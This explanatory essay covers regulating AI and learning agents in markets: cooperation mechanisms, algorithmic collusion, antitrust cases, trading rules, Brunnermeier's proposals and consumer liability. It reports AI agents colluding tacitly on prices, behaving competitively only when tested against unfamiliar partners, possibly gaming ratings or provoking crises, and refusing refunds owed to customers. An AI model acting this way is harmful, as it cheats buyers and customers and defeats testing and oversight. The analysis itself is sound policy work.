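Fines require an authority, but agents can also bind one another. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of doing this across four games, using five language models, one of them both with and without reasoning. Each model was told to maximise its own points.

In one of the games, a player can cooperate by giving up 1 so that the other gains 2. If both cooperate, each ends up with 2, and if neither does, each has 1. A player that refuses while the other cooperates gets 3 and leaves the other with 0 instead of 2. A contract can require that player to pay its partner 2, the harm it caused, like a Pigouvian tax paid to the victim. Refusing then earns 1, while cooperating earns 2.

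The table gives the share of the possible gain from cooperation that the models achieved across the four games. The last column shows the result after a simulation in which models that earned more became more common.

| Mechanism | How it works | Gain achieved | After selection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | The players meet once | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation | Partners change each round, and players see their partner's record | 23% to 32% | Not calculated |
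| Repetition | The same players meet again with probability 0.8 | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | Players can let a third party with a published plan choose for them | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | Players agree on payments that depend on what each does | 80% | 100% |

Selection is a demanding test because it removes models that lose out by cooperating. It eliminated most of the little cooperation there was when no mechanism was in place, but contracts, mediators or repetition made cooperation the more profitable strategy, and it spread.

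Repetition is the simplest rule to set up, since players only have to recognise one another and remember what happened. Contracts need a reliable record of each action and someone who can transfer the money. The experiment guaranteed both, and it also provided a mediator who always followed the published plan. In a real market, agents could look for loopholes or propose terms that favour themselves.

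Sellers could also use a contract against their customers. If every seller agreed to pay the others whenever it undercut them, the contract would enforce a cartel. Tewolde and colleagues recommend caution because cooperation among agents that ignore everyone else's interests may be collusion.

### Ratings, deposits and delayed payment

The poor result for reputation is surprising because online markets rely on it heavily. The models cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record. Telling them more about their partners' earlier partners made the results worse. But players couldn't refuse a partner with a bad record, and such refusals are the main way reputation works in markets.

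Clients could reward restraint in *AI Work*, a simulated freelance market. *Strategic Self-Improvement for Competitive Agents in AI Labour Markets* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2025) let language-model agents either bid for jobs or give up a round's work to train. Clients saw only prices and public ratings, and the ratings depended on how well an agent had done its previous jobs. Bad work therefore hurt an agent sooner, because a lower rating made the next job harder to win.

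Agents trained more when clients cared more about ratings, and bid lower when clients cared more about price. Clients did worse at both extremes, because skills fell when they cared too much about price and wages rose when they cared too little. When everyone could see the winning bids, agents undercut one another and trained less. Agents trained more when their pay depended on the quality of the work than when they received a flat fee, and clients got better value.

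Even with ratings, the expected end of the market affected choices. One agent reasoned that the game could end in any round, so it should take cash now instead of training. That may have been sensible, since training pays only if there are later jobs. In a separate comparison of agents built on GPT-5, the highest earners spent the smallest share of their time training, apparently because they chose what to train in more carefully.

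Rating companies publicly has no effect unless somebody acts on the ratings. *Evaluating LLM Agents as Human Simulators in Climate Social Dilemmas* (2026) describes a simulation in which companies receive public scores for their spending on climate protection. Profit-driven learning agents do little to raise their scores unless investors care a great deal about sustainability. Companies run by language models spend more than a planner maximising total profit would. Allowing them to talk to each other leads them to coordinate, sometimes in ways that resemble collusion, and to spend less.

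Agents can also buy good reviews or do careful work only for clients who leave ratings. Chiu and colleagues did not model such manipulation. Ratings also do not deter a seller that can return under a new name, like the one that earns 10 by cheating and 6 by trading honestly.

A deposit solves that problem by giving every identity something to lose. If the seller must put down 5 and forfeits it whenever a buyer proves a fraud, cheating nets only 5, so honesty pays better even at γ = 0. If buyers can prove only half of all frauds, the deposit must exceed 8.

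Delayed payment has a similar effect. Suppose each sale brings in 16, and the goods cost the seller 10 if they are sound and 6 if they are shoddy. If the platform holds the money until the buyer has checked the goods, a seller caught cheating gets nothing and loses 6. But the delay also hurts honest sellers. If it lasts one period, those with γ below 0.625 value the later 16 at less than the 10 they must spend now and may leave the market.

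Freelance platforms already hold payments and settle disputes, so they could enforce both rules. But they need a way to judge quality, and a seller that learns might start supplying goods that fail just after the platform releases the money. Tomašev and colleagues have proposed more ambitious infrastructure, which Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues summarise. Each agent would have a cryptographic identity that others can't forge, a tamper-resistant ledger would record its actions, and programs called smart contracts would check whether it had completed its task. These tools would make fraud harder to deny, though someone would still have to stop one owner from registering many identities.

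### Platforms that send buyers to cheaper sellers

Ratings and deposits don't help buyers when honest sellers all keep their prices high. An online marketplace can respond by changing which sellers its customers see. Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2023), in *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms*, study rules that show a seller to more customers when it cuts its price. In theory, such rules can benefit buyers greatly even if the sellers are infinitely patient and want to collude.

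In the pricing game of Calvano and colleagues, when both sellers charge 1.78, a seller that undercuts the other gains only about 0.03 in that period. Suppose the platform instead showed buyers only the cheaper seller, picking one at random if prices were equal. At 1.78, each seller would earn about 0.28 on average, and a seller that charged slightly less would earn about 0.55. The gain from undercutting would be roughly nine times as large.

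This simple version also makes punishment harsher, because the more expensive seller sells nothing. If undercutting set off a permanent price war that wiped out all profit, sellers with γ above about 0.5 would still do better by keeping prices high. Rhodes, Johnson and Wildenbeest (2020, working-paper version) likewise found that the simplest rules may not be enough when algorithms value the future highly.

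In simulations with Q-learners, Johnson and colleagues found that lower prices may require rules that depend on past behaviour and don't treat sellers equally. Such rules prevent the algorithms from taking turns as the favoured seller and sharing the profit. For instance, a platform could keep a seller that has cut its price in the best position until a rival undercuts that price by a clear margin, so the rival couldn't win back half the customers just by matching it.

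A platform can also learn its rule. *Learning to Mitigate AI Collusion on Economic Platforms* (2022) treats the platform as a leader that chooses a display rule to benefit buyers, knowing that Q-learning sellers will respond to it. In *Stackelberg POMDP* (2022), the rule sets a price ceiling based on the prices that two sellers submit, and the platform shows every seller priced at or below it. The platform must commit to one rule for a range of production costs. A fixed ceiling of 1.5 would protect buyers when the product costs 1 to make, but would leave them with nothing to buy when it costs 1.6. But sellers may learn which prices raise a flexible ceiling.

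Steering needs little extra information because the platform already sees every price. Sellers could adapt by moving part of the price into delivery fees or by offering worse products. They can also coordinate on something other than price. In *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025), learning sellers choose their prices and their bids for advertising on the platform. When enough customers find searching burdensome, the algorithms learn to keep advertising bids low, which reduces the sellers' costs and brings prices below the competitive level.

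The platform might respond by charging sellers a higher commission. This takes away part of the benefit to buyers, though prices stay lower than they would be without the algorithms. A platform that earns its money from advertising therefore has reason to break up coordination that helps its customers, and may have less reason to break up coordination that harms them.

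## Do existing laws and financial safeguards reach the problem?

A marketplace that earns more when prices are high has little reason to bring them down, so public authorities have to do it. Their rules already cover some of the harm learning agents can do. In many places a firm is legally responsible for an agent that cheats its customers, and European trading firms must test their algorithms before using them. The law is weakest against programs that learn to keep prices high without anyone agreeing to it.

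### Collusion without an agreement

Competition law deals with an externality, since sellers who stop competing harm buyers. In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade, but not high prices as such. Perkins Coie's *Algorithmic Price Fixing* explains that when a firm programs an algorithm to watch and respond to its rivals' prices, it is often hard to bring a legal claim if there was no actual agreement.

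According to Goldstein, regulators look for evidence of communication or intent because they have assumed that people would find it hard to keep up collusion without talking to one another. The Q-learners in his trading simulations colluded without messages or intent, so an investigator would find no such evidence to take to court. He argues that regulators may need a different approach for markets where algorithms trade. The same gap exists for the pricing programs of Calvano and colleagues, which needed only the last pair of prices as input.

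Lawmakers can't close the gap by forbidding firms to react to one another's prices, because that would also ban something buyers want, which is for shops to cut their prices when a rival does.

### State laws on pricing software

Several American states have instead passed laws against pricing software that competitors share. California's took effect on 1 January 2026. *Assembly Bill 325, effective January 1, 2026* (2025), a letter from the Division of Petroleum Market Oversight to petrol companies, explains its terms. A "common pricing algorithm" is any method, used by two or more persons, that uses competitors' data to influence a price. Using or distributing one is illegal as part of a conspiracy, or if someone coerces another firm into adopting the recommended price.

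The law also makes it easier to start a case, because a complaint must make a conspiracy plausible but needn't present facts that tend to rule out independent action. This could matter a great deal with algorithms, since the best evidence is usually inside the defendant's software, which the plaintiff can't inspect at the outset.

| State | What the law covers | In force from | Could it reach separate programs that only read public prices? |
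| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New York | Rent software that collects and processes data from two or more owners or managers | December 2025 | Perhaps, as the text doesn't exempt public rents |
| California | Shared pricing tools, with a conspiracy or coercion | January 2026 | No |
| Connecticut | Rent software that uses competitors' nonpublic data | January 2026 | No |
| New Jersey | Coordinated rents, including by tacit agreement | July 2027 | Perhaps |

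The last column is an interpretation that no court has tested. For California, it rests on the legislature's analysis, quoted in Paul Weiss' *California Restricts Use of Common Pricing Algorithms*, that the law does not affect firms' proprietary pricing tools. In New York, under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), a landlord must have followed the software's recommendations knowingly or with reckless disregard to violate the law.

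The New Jersey Legislature's *Forbidding the Algorithmic Inflation of Rent (FAIR) Act* (2026) goes furthest. It defines a tacit agreement as mutual consent shown without verbal or written communication, and a pattern of conduct can be enough to show it. But a court would still have to find consent. Two landlords whose programs had separately learned to punish rent cuts could argue that they never consented and didn't know what the programs were doing.

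These laws are too recent to provide much evidence about rents. Because they start on different dates, economists may later be able to compare rents in one state with rents in another where the same software is still legal.

### What RealPage has to change

The most important American case concerns RealPage, the country's largest supplier of commercial rent-setting software for apartment buildings. The government alleged that its products used landlords' confidential data to recommend rents to their competitors. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) describes the settlement:

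- When the software recommends a rent, it may generally use only the owner's own data and public information.
- RealPage may train its models on other landlords' confidential data only if the data are at least 12 months old and don't come from active leases.
- If the software limits how far a rent can move, the limit must be the same for increases and decreases. According to the Justice Department, earlier features had restricted decreases.
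- A monitor will check compliance for three years, which the government can extend by up to 18 months.

A federal judge approved the settlement in May 2026, as Dixon (2026), in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, reported.

The limits on data could weaken collusion among programs even where there is no agreement. Suppose a landlord advertises an apartment for $2,000 a month but offers an unadvertised free month on a yearly lease, which lowers the real rent to about $1,833. A rival that sees only the advertisement doesn't know about the cut and can't punish it. With confidential lease data, the rival's software could respond at once. But the settlement does little about programs that learn from advertised rents, which remain available to everyone.

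### Europe's wider definition

European Union law covers "concerted practices" as well as agreements. Linsey McCallum, acting head of the EU's competition department, said in March 2026 that enforcers could act on an exchange of sensitive information without proving an agreement (Crofts, 2026, *Pricing algorithms throwing up 'red flags' in EU scrutiny, McCallum says*). She added that a large review of pricing algorithms had found some "red flags". The law firm Stephenson Harwood noted in 2026 that several investigations were under way but none had yet produced an infringement decision.

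Even this definition may not cover programs that learn on their own. *Algorithmic Collusion*, an analysis of the EU rules, finds that attributing an algorithm's conduct to a firm is fairly straightforward when the algorithm reacts predictably, but much harder when it acts autonomously.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has a power that comes closer to filling the gap. According to its *AI and collusion* (2026), the CMA can investigate a whole market and may be able to remedy harmful coordination without establishing whether firms reached any understanding. Such an investigation addresses future harm and doesn't fine firms for past conduct, so they would keep what they had already earned. That seems reasonable when nobody intended the harm, though it deters firms less than a fine would.

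The CMA's cases have been more conventional. In 2016 it found that two online poster sellers had agreed not to undercut each other and used software to carry out the agreement. In March 2026 it opened an investigation into Hilton, IHG, Marriott and the data company CoStar over suspected information sharing, as TLT's *CMA focus on AI and competition law* reports.

The CMA also suggests that firms using language models to set prices consider explicitly telling the models not to collude. In the experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, a written ban barely reduced severe collusion, so such an instruction is weak protection unless somebody also monitors the prices.

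### Testing duties and kill switches

Trading firms in the EU have had to follow detailed rules on algorithms since 2018, and Britain kept similar rules after it left the EU. A firm must first test an algorithm outside the live market to show that it behaves as intended, doesn't contribute to disorderly trading and still works under stress. The firm must then introduce it with limits on how much it can trade. It must also monitor its trading in real time, review its systems every year and have a kill function that can cancel all its outstanding orders at once.

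These rules mainly guard against faulty software, though they also limit the cost to other traders. A failure at Knight Capital, an American broker, showed the need for them in August 2012. A faulty update sent millions of unintended orders into the market, and the firm lost about $460 million in the 45 minutes it took staff to stop the program.

The tests suit a program whose designer has decided what it should do, but a learning agent chooses its own strategy. Goldstein points out that examining each algorithm in isolation is not enough, because its environment consists of other algorithms that are also learning.

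A pricing program that has learned to charge high prices can stop doing so during a test. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched trained programs with new partners, the learned strategy largely disappeared. An examiner who tested a program against an unfamiliar opponent would see it compete, but it might return to high prices with its usual partner. A better test would include copies of the programs it actually faces.

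### Trading halts and batch auctions

A kill switch stops one firm's trading, while a trading halt, or circuit breaker, stops trading in a single security or a whole market. In the United States, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 share index normally pauses trading for 15 minutes, a 13% fall pauses it again, and a 20% fall closes the market for the day. The pause gives people time to find out what is happening and decide whether to buy. This limits an externality in which each forced sale in a falling market lowers the asset's price for its other holders.

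American trading halts took effect four times in March 2020, and trading resumed in an orderly way each time. But in January 2016, when China had a rule that paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market after a 7% fall, shares fell through both limits on two days in the first week. The second time took less than half an hour of trading, and the authorities suspended the rule. One explanation is the "magnet effect", in which traders hurry to sell before a halt locks them in and so make the halt more likely. China's two limits were also very close together.

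Batch auctions slow trading at all times. The exchange collects orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then executes them together at a single price, so being slightly faster than a rival brings little advantage. Brunnermeier also recommends them against collusion, along with random clearing times and less detailed public data, to hide who has stopped colluding and to delay retaliation.

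In the earlier example of two speculators, holding back was more profitable at any γ above about 0.53 when the other speculator responded to cheating one period later. If the response takes ten periods, γ must exceed about 0.94. A speculator with γ = 0.99 would still hold back, so a modest delay doesn't stop very patient programs from holding back.

Hiding information could also replace learned punishment with the excessive caution that Dou, Goldstein and Ji found in very noisy markets. A regulator would need to hide enough information to keep agents from learning to punish, but not so much that they become too cautious.

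### Programs that could profit from a crisis

In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the whole financial system, warned that AI models might learn that periods of stress are profitable and act to make them more likely. It also warned that firms using similar models could take similar positions and then sell at the same time.

The first danger arises only if a program has some foresight. Suppose a program earns 20 more than usual during a crash, and that heavy selling today costs it 5 but raises the chance of a crash in the next period from 1% to 40%. The expected gain next period is 0.39 × 20 = 7.8, so selling is worthwhile if the discount factor γ is above about 0.64. A completely myopic program would not sell. The Committee was describing a possibility, not something it had observed. The closest evidence is the simulation in which planning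 algorithms learned to create bubbles.

The scientific advisers of the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors the EU's financial system, published a broader report later in 2025. They worried that AI could make familiar weaknesses worse, because many firms may depend on a few suppliers, use similar models, trust those models too much and react very quickly. Their proposals include stronger circuit breakers, revised capital and liquidity requirements, labels on financial products that use AI, and "skin in the game", meaning that those who supply or use an AI system bear part of its losses.

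Requiring funds to risk their own money addresses losses that would otherwise fall on others. For example, a strategy might earn 1 on 199 days out of 200 and lose 100 on the remaining day. A fund that uses this strategy, pays out its profits and keeps a reserve of 50 can lose only that 50, and its lenders bear the other 50. If the fund has to keep 100 in reserve, it bears the whole loss.

### Brunnermeier's case for blunter rules

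Brunnermeier presented the most far-reaching proposals to central bankers at Jackson Hole, Wyoming, in August 2026. His central idea is "asymmetric understanding", in which an AI agent trained on human writing may predict how people will respond, while people can't translate its decision rule into ideas they understand. People may not understand the agent's reasons even when they have all the data, so the problem goes beyond unequal information.

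He calls circuit breakers useful but thinks capable agents could exploit them. An agent might strengthen the magnet effect, trigger a halt to freeze its rivals, or take a position ahead of the auction that reopens the market.

A kill switch for all AI trading could do even more harm. Many firms hold one position to offset the risk of another, and a sudden stop could leave them with only one of the two. Lenders would demand more collateral, and few buyers would remain because algorithms do most of the trading that keeps markets liquid. Brunnermeier calls the kill switch an illusion because the authorities will not dare to use it if people can no longer trade without the machines.

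His main remedy is to divide the market into two venues, one for fast trading by AI agents and one for slower, simpler orders. If the AI venue failed, essential trading could move to the other, where people would have kept up their skills. He accepts that the division would make trading less efficient in normal times. It would also be hard to enforce, because a person on the slow venue could type in whatever a program suggested.

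He also wants strict, simple rules. A common rule limits a trader's value-at-risk, an estimate of the loss the trader will exceed on only, say, one day in 100. The strategy that loses 100 on one day in 200 shows no loss by this measure, so an agent told to maximise returns within the limit might well choose it. A flat limit on the largest possible loss would rule out that strategy, but also some sensible trades, and Brunnermeier admits that blunt rules are a retreat.

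Other proposals follow from the same reasoning:

- Firms would have to show that a suspicious outcome was not collusion, and could be liable for the outcome itself.
- Regulators would require traders to use different AI designs, which should make coordination harder.
- A person would authorise trades above a certain size. Brunnermeier sees the weakness here, since someone who doesn't understand a trade can only approve it blindly.
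- Supervisors would always have a more capable model than the firms they supervise.
- Central banks would give fewer hints about their plans and, where they need to be unpredictable, choose at random within limits they had announced. Agents could otherwise work out when a central bank would rescue a market and take risks in the expectation of help.

Shifting the burden of proof to firms would fill the gap that Goldstein describes, but it could punish innocent ones. High margins can also come from better demand forecasts or a shortage, and a firm may be unable to explain a program it didn't write.

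### A reward that the agent doesn't fully trust

Brunnermeier suggests that regulators who want to avoid blunt rules influence how developers build the agents. One approach is to leave the reward explicitly incomplete. The agent then treats its reward and instructions as partial evidence of what people want, and infers the rest from how regulators and central banks behave.

An agent that is uncertain of its reward has a reason to let people overrule it. Suppose it thinks a trade has a 60% chance of gaining 10 for the people it serves and a 40% chance of losing them 10. Going ahead is worth 2 on average, but asking an overseer who always knows the answer is worth 6, because the overseer would stop the trade if it were bad. An agent that was certain of its reward would see no benefit in asking.

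This addresses the use of a poor proxy as reward, and it could also address costs to others if the agent learned to count them. But it is hard to reconcile with the rest of Brunnermeier's argument, because the agent has less reason to defer to people when they understand it less. If the overseer judges trades correctly only 60% of the time, for example, the agent does no better by asking than by going ahead.

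### The case against his scenario

Brunnermeier describes his paper as speculative and his scenario as a tail risk, an unlikely but very damaging outcome. He expects AI to make financial advice cheaper, improve risk management and help supervisors, and thinks these benefits probably outweigh the dangers.

Raghuram Rajan of the University of Chicago, replying at the symposium in *Discussion of Brunnermeier's "Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance"*, questions whether markets will set people against AI, since both sides will have people using AI. Like AI, people can be hard to understand and may not do what their employers want. Finance already manages this with capital, collateral, borrowing limits and requirements that decision-makers share in losses, none of which requires a supervisor to know what anyone is thinking.

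Rajan also asks whether AI might supply liquidity when people panic. He sees identical behaviour by many agents as perhaps the greatest danger, but expects differences in design and training to make it less likely. He concludes that policy changes need more experience and debate.

This argument is persuasive against the more drastic ideas, such as deliberate vagueness by central banks, which would have drawbacks now to protect against something that may never happen. It is less persuasive against better tests or an emergency trading venue, which would also help in an ordinary software failure. Saphir reported for Reuters that central bankers at the meeting were mostly occupied with more immediate problems.

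### Duties on large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act deals more directly with systems trained on engagement. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess each year whether their services, including their ranking systems, create systemic risks, such as harm to users' mental health. They must take reasonable steps to reduce those risks, pay for independent audits and offer at least one way of ranking content that isn't based on profiling. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover.

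These duties address harm to users and the use of short-term proxies as reward. In 2024 TikTok launched a version of its app in France and Spain that gave people points for activities such as watching videos. The European Commission objected that TikTok had not assessed the risks first, and within four months TikTok agreed to withdraw the rewards programme from the EU. In February 2026 the Commission reached the preliminary view that TikTok's endless scrolling, automatic playback and personalised recommendations also broke the law.

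The first case shows that the Commission can stop a feature quickly, but there is little evidence on whether users are better off under the Act. Risk assessments based on short tests may also miss slow changes. Pandora's listeners, for example, took more than a year to react fully to extra adverts.

### Who answers for an agent that cheats a customer?

The UK Competition and Markets Authority's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) tells businesses that they are responsible for an AI agent's actions in the same way as for an employee's, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. For example, a firm that uses an agent to handle refunds should build customers' legal rights into the agent's instructions, have an experienced person review its decisions regularly, and correct mistakes quickly. A firm that breaks consumer law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide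 turnover and may also have to compensate customers.

A Canadian tribunal reached a similar result in 2024. Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about C$800.

It is therefore clearer how the law applies than how well it works in practice. Suppose an agent refuses $3.50 refunds, as some of the vending agents did, and one customer in 100 pursues a complaint. If the seller then has to pay only the refund, each refusal costs it 3.5 cents on average. A successful complaint would have to cost the seller $350 to cancel out what it gains from refusing. Few people will go to court over $3.50, so deterrence depends on authorities that look for patterns across many small cases.

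Some American states protect customers from a different kind of overcharging. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Algorithmic Pricing Under Fire*, since October 2026 large food shops in Maryland generally may not use personal data to charge a particular customer more for food that is exempt from sales tax. This could protect a regular customer whom a program has identified as unlikely to leave. But the state must give a shop 45 days to correct a violation before taking action, and a shop that corrects it in time faces no penalty for it.

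The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, treat software, including AI, as a product. People can claim compensation from its maker for injury, damaged property or lost data without proving carelessness. The rules don't cover purely financial losses such as a refused refund, so the customer still has to rely on consumer and contract law. In 2025, the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made it easier to prove fault when an AI system causes harm.
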